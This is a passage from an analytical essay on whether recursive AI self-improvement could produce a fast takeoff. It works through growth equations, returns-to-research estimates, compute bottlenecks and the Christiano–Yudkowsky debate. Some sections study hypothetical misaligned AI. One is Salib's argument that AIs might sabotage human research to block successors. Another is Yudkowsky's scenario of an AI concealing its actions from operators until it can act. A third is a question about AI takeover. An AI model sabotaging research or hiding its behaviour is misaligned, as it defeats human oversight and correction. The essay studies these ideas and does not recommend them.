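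People can also do the parts of the work that AI can't. Suppose AI did 99% of the work of AI research instantly and people did the last 1% at their usual pace. Research would go a hundred times as fast, so a year's progress would take less than four days. This ignores the wait for chips and experiments, which could easily limit the pace instead. Still, the example suggests that AI could greatly speed up AI research without being general even within that field, and Tadepalli's result that an explosion doesn't require full automation supports this.

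The claim that explosive feedback requires AGI is unproven and probably too strong. A weaker claim, that it requires AI and people together to be able to clear every bottleneck quickly, is easier to defend. But this requirement is much less reassuring, because AI needs only enough ability to make the human share of the work small.

The ability to direct research is a good candidate for what AI systems still lack. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best where a system can check its results with formal proofs, and worst where it can rely only on its own judgement. They divide the problem of choosing a research direction into checking whether an idea worked, which better tests can help with, and deciding which ideas deserve a test. They also describe "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but it builds up no knowledge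 of how to do research. An AI that could choose research directions well and had overcome this amnesia might still be nowhere near AGI in the ordinary sense.

### Self-reference

People have proposed other preconditions besides AGI. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest that a system may need to understand itself before its improvements can build on one another.

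In the late 1940s John von Neumann noticed that a factory is usually more complicated than its products, whereas living things have descendants at least as complex as themselves. He proposed that machines below a critical size build things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build others as complex or more so, in a process that can become explosive. To copy itself, such a machine needs both the working machinery and a description of that machinery.

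Under Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any computable rule *f* that turns one program into another has some program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. For example, if *f* turns any program *x* into a program that prints the text of *x*, then *e* prints its own text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the same technique to construct a program that simulates itself. They call this ability introspection and suggest that it may be required for complete and autonomous self-improvement. In their review of the evidence on current language models, they find only "quasi-introspection", meaning that the models can monitor themselves to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their own workings.

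This is a much weaker barrier than the word "threshold" suggests. The theorem proves that self-describing programs exist, but not that improvement requires one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say plainly that their verdict on current models is an assessment of how the models are built and doesn't follow from the theorem alone. They also have no numerical measure of how close a model is to the threshold.

An AI can avoid much of the problem by building a successor instead of modifying itself. Human researchers have improved AI without being able to access the circuits of their own brains. A coding agent in a laboratory can read the training program, inspect the data and run the next model as a separate system. Access to its own weights also doesn't guarantee that an AI will improve much. When researchers let the 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights, it made only modest gains.

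Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, so no program can correctly judge every possible change. People can't either, but researchers still make progress by testing the changes they try, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does the same.

### Information from outside

A system that learns only from its own output has nothing to correct its mistakes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang collect several results that support this. When language models criticise and revise their own answers, the gains usually stop after a few attempts. Without outside feedback, models often fail to fix their reasoning and can make correct answers worse. Training each generation of models on text written by the previous one can cause "model collapse", a gradual loss of variety and of rare knowledge.

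Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation across nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less, and less consistently. The revised texts moved towards the way the revising model normally writes, which isn't the same as correcting the first draft's errors.

Some outside information is probably a precondition, then, but a very easy one to meet. The information doesn't have to come from people, and for many tasks a computer can produce as much as the budget allows. For example, it can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a proof is valid. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. According to Scientific American, it beat earlier versions that had already defeated the best human players. The only outside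 information it needed was the rules of Go, which determined who won each practice game.

AI research is harder to score automatically than Go but easier than literary translation. A computer can measure how well a new model predicts text, which is all that AutoResearch needs. It can't so easily measure whether a new idea will matter in models a thousand times larger, or whether a higher test score reflects a useful ability. Answering those questions takes large experiments, which require time and chips. The need for such experiments could slow a takeoff a great deal, but it doesn't by itself mean that a precondition is missing today.

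Some researchers are now trying to improve the test along with the system. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention, the evaluators and the agents evolve together, within limited periods that keep the target from shifting too fast. If this works well, a fixed benchmark will no longer limit how far such a system can improve. This approach also brings back EURISKO's problem, because a system that can influence its own score can raise it without getting better.

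### Motive

An AI that could improve itself might choose not to. Salib argues that such an AI would face the same danger people face when they build a machine more capable than themselves. He uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how an AI would act if it pursued goals competently.

His example is an AI that people have trained to make paper clips. During training it earned rewards for bending metal, so it has come to value bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The designers would see this as an improvement, but the first AI would see a powerful rival that will use up all the metal. The first AI couldn't easily copy its goals directly into the successor either, because they are spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

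Something like this happens in real systems. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with more keys than chests, it still collected all the keys, including the useless ones, because it had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk, and aligning a successor (giving it goals that match its own).

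| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does |
| --- | --- |
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves until it sees the risk, then stops to work on alignment |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both |
| Alignment, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

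Salib thinks seeing the risk is easiest, advancing AI is harder, and solving alignment is hardest, which makes the third row the most likely. Most people can follow a story about a dangerous machine, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a while when AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". The AIs might sabotage human research to stop people from building something more dangerous.

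Salib's argument depends mostly on the condition that AIs have their way. In a footnote, he excludes narrow systems that people use to improve AI and that aren't aware of their own situation. He calls them a serious danger but says they aren't self-improving in his sense. Much of the current use of AI to improve AI fits this description, or at least doesn't depend on what the AI wants. People at Anthropic decide to build another Claude, and the current one writes most of the code.

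A LessWrong question by KvmanThinking (2025), *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, similarly suggests that an AI would already need to be very intelligent to keep its goals intact while improving itself, perhaps intelligent enough to take over without any improvement. The replies argue that an AI's reluctance to improve itself would not necessarily prevent self-improvement. Its makers can have it do the work anyway. And if 99 out of 100 AI agents refuse to build a successor that might not share their goals, the hundredth can still build it, either because it doesn't care or because it wrongly believes that the successor will share its goals.

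Other participants doubt that such systems have stable goals to protect. When asked to speed up low-level code, one of today's agents usually works out which operations to reorder and writes some tests. It's very unlikely to check whether the code will help train a competitor. KvmanThinking answers that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve that goal, which is true if the system pursues the goal consistently. It is unclear whether the systems that do AI research will pursue goals consistently before they have transformed the field.

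AIs' reluctance to improve themselves could block a takeoff only if nearly all capable AIs held back and also stopped people from going ahead without them. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate well enough to do this, perhaps by showing one another their code. They would have to be far more capable and better coordinated than the agents that already do much of the work of AI development. Reluctance might delay the later stages of a takeoff, but it does little to prevent the early ones.

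### When people disagree about whether AGI exists

Even if a fast takeoff requires AGI, that is reassuring only to people who are confident that AGI doesn't exist yet. The chance that a takeoff could begin today can't be higher than the chance that AGI already exists. That limit was close to zero when nearly everyone agreed that AGI didn't exist, but by September 2026 people were disputing whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, counted as AGI. For someone who thought there was a 20% chance that it did, the limit was at least 20%.

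This doesn't mean that there was a 20% chance of a takeoff, because AGI might be necessary but not enough. If Astra was AGI, the lack of an immediate fast takeoff suggests that something else was missing, such as enough chips or better judgment about what to research. If Astra wasn't AGI, the old argument still holds for whatever ability it lacked, and anyone who relies on that argument should be able to name that ability.

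Scientific American notes that people keep changing their definitions of AGI as machines master new skills. Some of those changes are reasonable, because early definitions left out things that mattered. But if the definition changes every time a model meets it, AGI comes to mean "whatever would cause a takeoff", and the argument becomes circular again. It is more useful to say that no model can yet choose good research problems without human help. Anthropic described a large gap of this kind in June 2026, and outsiders with enough access could check whether each new model has closed it.

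## The conditions under which self-improvement speeds up

A technology can help improve itself for decades without runaway progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power better tools for designing chips. Each improvement in AI makes more research possible, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress accelerates if the first effect is stronger. Economists have a standard equation for comparing the two effects.

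### The growth equation

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. The economist Charles Jones proposed this equation in 1995 for technology in general:

rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The constant δ (delta) only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each time efficiency doubles, the percentage growth rate the same researchers can achieve falls by about 24%.

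With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows whenever β is above zero. Companies have avoided this so far by hiring more people and buying more chips. AI offers another way, because an AI that does research becomes a larger workforce when it becomes more efficient. If it needs half as much compute as before, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research labour is then compute times efficiency, or *L* = *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes:

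rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The new exponent on *A* is *p* = 1 + λ − β. With compute held fixed, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate if *p* is 1. That rate rises over time if *p* is above 1 and falls if *p* is below 1.

Since *p* is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, the test can also be written as a ratio, *r* = λ/β. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two numbers are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1 and the literature uses the letter *r* for both. Either is enough to determine whether progress accelerates, but the pace of the acceleration depends on *p*, and the same *p* can occur with different values of *r*. For example, *p* is 1.2 both when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4 and when λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, but *r* is 1.5 in the first case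 and 3 in the second.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who derives the exponent this way, cautions that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out any gain in intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats the equation as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming smarter.

### How quickly the doublings shorten

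Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. With λ again at 0.6 and β at 0.4, doubling the AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by about 1.52, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by about 0.76. Together they multiply it by 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long.

Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. These are the lengths of the later ones, in months:

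| Doubling | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Second | 6.9 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Third | 7.9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 9.1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | 10.4 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Tenth | 20.9 | 6 | 1.7 |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | about 46 |

In the last column, infinitely many doublings fit into 46 months. Mathematicians call this a singularity, which appears on a chart as a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The result suggests that something the equation leaves out must limit growth before then.

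Even this runaway process starts slowly. The first five doublings, which make AI 32 times as efficient, take 23 months, and the first twenty, which make it about a million times as efficient, take 43. If the equation held throughout, the part that happens in days or weeks would come only at the very end, after years of visible progress. For takeoff to be fast from the beginning, *p* has to be much higher or the first doubling much shorter.

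### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equation also assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to train, test and release the better model first. This delay sets the generation time, which may be the most neglected number in the dispute.

If *p* stays at 1.2 but each round takes two months, and nothing learned during a round helps until it ends, efficiency is about 3,300 times its starting level at month 46, when the original equation reaches infinity. Growth continues to accelerate after that. Each round more than doubles efficiency, and the round that begins in month 60 multiplies it almost sixfold. The doubling time is by then shorter than a round, since efficiency can double several times in one round. But efficiency never becomes infinite, because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

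Ord proves that this holds in general. Growth reaches a singularity if and only if two conditions are met:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
2. The improvements, added together, have no upper limit.

If rounds of improvement last one year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, they take two years in total, and adding the same small amount in every round is enough for a singularity. If the rounds never get shorter than some minimum, no amount of improvement per round will produce one. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop with halving rounds in 1985. In his example, AIs doing the research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, one year for the next doubling and half a year for the one after, and reach infinite speed at the end of year four.

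Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions in seconds, but these improvements probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to produce gains, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expects a self-improving system to speed up as AI takes over work from people, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster pace before it levels off. For example, if each two-month round doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise 64-fold in a year.

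Even a tenfold speed-up with no change in the shape of the curve would be dangerous. Ord points out that it would squeeze a decade of progress into each year. But generation time, the length of one round of self-improvement, does rule out one version of the sudden takeoff. If a round takes two months, repeated self-improvement can't take AI from human level to far beyond it in a week. A rise that fast needs either rounds that last hours or a single round that produces nearly all the improvement, as in Byrnes's scenario.

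### Capability and efficiency

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research. Taken literally, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

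Tadepalli separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If compute and human labour are fixed, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people end up limiting progress. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, and extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. Then even unlimited AI labour can make research at most ten times as productive. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses as a baseline, the limit is about 370 times, so a lot depends on this assumption. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks.

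Each of the two kinds of progress has its own *r*, and both values have to exceed 1. To calculate *r* for efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of the estimated yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research staff at leading laboratories (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because no public list of AI research tasks records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons as a substitute, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Counting only the horizon growth that comes from better software, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45.

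Both figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges in published work:

| | Baseline | 95% of draws | Share of draws above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Returns to capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on how wide the ranges are, and the median draw for capability was only 2.01, well below the baseline. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws is more robust. The actual rate of efficiency improvement matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

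The capability figure may be weaker evidence than its size suggests, because METR's tasks take skilled people at most about 16 hours. The work that seems hardest to automate, such as deciding which research programme to pursue, takes months. An AI could complete every task of up to 16 hours and still lack the judgement to run a laboratory.

In Tadepalli's model, the share of the work done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and an explosion can still happen. So full automation isn't a precondition, which supports METR's objection to Anthropic's risk report. But the model can't show what would happen after full automation, and it counts superhuman research judgement only as a gain in efficiency.

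### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from the opposite end. Their 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought assumed that AI had already taken over all of AI research and asked whether progress would then accelerate. Their range for *r* runs from 1 to 4, so on nearly all of it the answer is yes. Tadepalli compares it with estimates by Davidson and Houlden, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill, who looked at how efficiency had responded to research effort in particular fields:

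| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software progress | – | 1–4 |

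Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values well below it. The estimates also come from periods when people did nearly all the research, and AI systems doing research may duplicate each other's work either more or less than people do.

The difference between 1.07 and 4 matters as much as the difference between 0.83 and 1.07. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 1.07, *p* is about 1.04, each doubling is less than 3% shorter than the last, and an infinite series of doublings takes more than 18 years. If *r* is 4, the series takes 22 months. So even if AI has passed the threshold for an explosion, that alone is no reason to expect a fast takeoff.

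Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is strong enough now, with AI doing only part of the work. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their test multiplies three numbers:

1. **The return to research.** They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1.
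2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the index.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much each extra point raises research productivity. Nobody has measured it well.

Progress accelerates without outside help if the product is above 1, so each point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be over the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

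Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the real effect using the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point over those 16 points. Reaching 15% a point would have required a ninefold productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the staff probably overestimated the effect, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

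The conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Nine per cent a point is an average, and the effect has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the effect would have been 19% a point, well above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Replacing their threefold figure with that one, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%. On the other hand, if productivity had only doubled, which is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the effect would be only about 4% a point. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

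### Compute and other bottlenecks

AIs that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run copies of themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments. If AI supplied a hundred times as much research labour but the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, research might hardly speed up.

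How much it would speed up depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, for instance through more careful thought about which ones to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally to begin with:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research with 100 times the labour and the same experiments |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No change |
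| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

Below 1, the speed has a ceiling, however much labour is added. At 0.5, even infinite labour only doubles the speed. In the growth equation, extra labour counts for less as labour becomes plentiful, and *p* eventually drops below 1, so an explosion could begin and then stall.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on AI companies. Their estimates ranged from fixed proportions to easy substitution, which is nearly the whole range in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying the labour and compute given to research teams and comparing the results, though this would be expensive.

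There is a reasonable case that limited compute would slow self-improvement less than it seems. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models like it. AI with better judgement might also need fewer experiments. But this helps much less if experiments are informative only when they use models nearly as large as the newest ones. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how often experiments need models that large.

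The size of training runs may also limit self-improvement. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt older language models with and without particular innovations to see where past gains in efficiency had come from. Efficiency rose almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and they attributed a factor of about 2,700 to innovations that help mainly at large scale. That leaves a factor of only 2.6 from innovations that would have helped at any scale. If so, much of what looks like progress in software depended on ever larger training runs and might stop in a takeoff with a fixed number of chips. In Tadepalli's formula, using only the part that doesn't depend on scale would lower the returns to efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more compute every year, and would look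 for other methods if hardware were fixed.

Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with the technological one. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent it as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so a shortage of chips looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, which hasn't happened, and Ord's result about generation times suggests that the singularity wouldn't happen with a realistic delay between rounds. Data centres also take a long time to build, and local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at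 least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Software can also be a bottleneck. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, progress will speed up until those parts are nearly as good as they can get, and then the neglected parts will limit further progress. For example, low-level code that already runs at half its maximum speed can only double in speed once. AlphaEvolve's small savings fit this pattern.

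The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has used the phrase "lossy self-improvement" for a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI but part of each gain is lost. A better model produces more ideas, but some fail in testing, duplicate other work or are delayed by a shortage of chips. According to METR's note, he reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Such losses surely exist, but whether they prevent an intelligence explosion depends on their size. A loop that loses half of every gain can still accelerate if the remaining half is large enough.

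### What crossing the threshold looks like

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev, a mathematician who models AI research as a loop with losses and delays, condenses all this into one number, which plays the same role as *k* in Fermi's reactor. He takes how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity, multiplies it by the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system, and divides by the rate at which research is getting harder. If the result is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and if it is below 1, the effects die away.

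This condition does not require a particular level of ability. A fairly weak AI could meet it if its improvements carried over easily to its successors, while even a very strong AI could fall short if the remaining ideas were hard enough. Self-improvement could therefore speed up before AGI, although each company would still need AI good enough at research to make the number large.

The threshold doesn't depend on the speed of progress either. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more money and more researchers make everything happen faster without moving the system across the threshold. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether a runaway has started.

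Delay also limits the speed of a runaway. However much research a company does in each round, the growth rate of a small lead can't exceed the natural logarithm of Burtsev's number, divided by the length of the delay. If the number is 1.5 and improvements take six months to feed back, the lead needs at least ten months to double.

Several companies can cross the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers or hiring. Progress would die out at either laboratory on its own, but together they produce 1.1 further improvements for each one made, which is above the threshold of 1. An evaluator who checked each laboratory separately would miss this.

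Burtsev also ran scenarios with values he chose for illustration, not as forecasts. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With fairly weak feedback, his number rises a little above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI arrives, yet the gap between AGI and superintelligence still shrinks to about 12 years. With very strong feedback, AGI arrives after four and a half years and the gap is less than six months. The scenarios show that a system can pass in and out of the runaway state without an obvious takeoff.

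Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude a singularity unless people already know the form of the equation, because the outcome depends on how returns behave afterwards. For example, if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would be faster than exponential but never reach a vertical asymptote, even though the first three months would look like the start of a singularity.

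A fast takeoff through self-improvement needs AI that can do most of the research, returns well above the threshold, short rounds of improvement, and enough compute for experiments. Nobody has shown that all four conditions are in place, and the best available estimate, though rough, suggests that the loop is still too weak. That is a decent reason to doubt that a takeoff is imminent.

It is a much weaker reason to expect a clear signal when runaway growth does begin. Moving *p* from 0.98 to 1.02 shortens the second doubling in the earlier example by about five days, which would be hard to detect when published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Even at *p* = 1.2, a year of runaway growth makes AI about 4.5 times as efficient, compared with 4 times on the old exponential trend, and most people would attribute the difference to a good year. After two years the figures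 are 38 and 16, and anyone with good data could see the difference 22 months before the curve goes vertical.

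## Whether weaker versions would appear first

In the growth equation, AI that helps a little with research exists long before AI that helps a lot. Paul Christiano expects the real world to work the same way. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* starts from a commonplace about technology: someone who can build a useful thing could usually have built a slightly worse one slightly earlier. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

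1. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it.
2. The mediocre one will still be worth using, so companies will use it and research will speed up.
3. By the time the excellent one arrives, AI will already have changed the world enough for people to notice.

The profit motive supports the second step. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth someone's while to raise half as much for a weaker AI that could transform the world, and collect enormous profits in the meantime.

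Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then argued about it with Christiano in an online chat. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano explained why he expected the early stages to be slow enough for people to notice. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they are, so progress at that point would have a familiar pace. He asked why AI would overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when it could already have done so at one doubling a year. He also argued that if a system could take off in a day, then years earlier there should have been one that could take off in a month, and that one would have taken off first.

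Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still quick. He describes doubling times that shrink from twelve months to six and then to three, and if that pattern continued, all the doublings would take two years. AI Impacts, a research project on how AI might develop, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years.

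### The output-doubling test

Christiano turned his prediction into a test. He expects world output to double over some period of four years before it first doubles in a single year. He also expects a doubling in eight years before the first one in two. These are the growth rates involved:

| Time for world output to double | Average yearly growth |
| --- | --- |
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 3% |
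| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

If Christiano is right, the world will spend several years growing faster than any large economy normally does before things get very strange. But he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, the blogger Scott Alexander reports in his summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance at the time, down about 4% after the debate.

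The test is practical because statisticians already measure output, but it measures AI's economic effects, and AI could improve gradually without passing it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a much larger part that it doesn't. Even if the AI part accelerates smoothly, total output hardly changes until that part is nearly as big as the rest, and then rises sharply. Alexander makes a similar point in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* by comparing takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down. He was describing a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Three years of rapid change may not leave time for a four-year doubling first.

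A failed test would show that there had been little warning in the economy. There might still have been plenty of warning inside the laboratories, so the failure wouldn't show that AI had gone from human level to far beyond it in days.

### Precursors that change nothing

Yudkowsky guarantees that after any takeoff, however fast, someone will be able to look back and find weaker systems that pointed towards it. But he denies that those systems must have had a proportionate effect. Fermi's pile was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining, and nobody outside the room had reason to care. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also asks which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and did 10% as much business.

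One reason he gives why a nearly finished AI might have little effect on the economy is regulation. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes a year. In 2021 he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of spectacular growth first.

The other is concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything, and then act. A small gain in ability could therefore produce a complete change in behaviour. Christiano's argument seems to apply here too, because an AI that is mediocre at hiding things should come before one that is excellent at it, and people should catch the mediocre one. Yudkowsky replies that when an early system avoids doing things its operators would dislike,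 they will probably congratulate themselves on how well behaved it is. This is a good reply, because it means people can see a weaker version first and still get no warning.

The argument from regulation is much weaker for self-improvement than for the economy as a whole. A laboratory doesn't need a regulator's permission to let an AI write its training code. If AI can help with AI research, laboratories can use it the same day, so Christiano's weaker versions ought to appear there first. Yudkowsky answered in the chat that earlier versions of the technology might not have been useful for research, or that big companies might not have adopted them. AI coding tools are now useful, and companies such as Anthropic have adopted them very quickly.

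### Thresholds and bursts

Yudkowsky objected most strongly to the claim that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement. He replied that neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce completely different results. But a self-improvement loop just above the threshold may still grow very slowly, as Fermi's pile did.

He also notes that humans took only 10,000 years, an instant on the scale of evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being just about able to build AI. He concludes that AI might be mediocre at self-improvement for only a month, or possibly an hour, before becoming great at it.

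That conversion is close to arbitrary. If we match the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the 65 years between the founding of AI as a field in 1956 and the debate, 10,000 years becomes about eleven hours. Other starting points would give very different answers. The comparison also leaves out that those 10,000 years were so productive because people passed on knowledge through culture, which works much faster than genetic change. For a similar speedup, AI would have to improve itself far faster than human researchers can improve it, and Christiano asked how it could reach that speed without first improving itself about as fast as they do.

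Yudkowsky's better answer is that the decisive work might be narrow. AI as a whole could progress smoothly while one specialised application improved suddenly because someone found the missing piece. He compares this to a system that doesn't work at all until its designer learns of a particular training technique. He thinks AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained only a small amount of new technology, yet it still broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

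Christiano agrees that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he doesn't expect it at the leading edge of a crowded field, where people have already made the easy gains. He attributes AlphaGo's leap to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led, and says that even this leap amounted to only a few years of progress. He holds that research seldom produces something worth vastly more than was spent on it, and he expects AI to have absorbed trillions of dollars by the time it is close to taking off.

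The experiments with research agents fit his rule fairly well. Prime Intellect's agents, for example, improved only slightly on a training record that people had already worked hard to lower. But the rule allows for sudden jumps in areas that few people have worked on. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would come from such an area, and the trillions spent on language models would do little to make its arrival more gradual.

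Christiano also allows for one route to a sudden takeoff in a field that everybody is watching. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, those abilities could build up unused. Progress could then jump once people started using it. He called a hard takeoff "very likely" in that case.

### Chimpanzees

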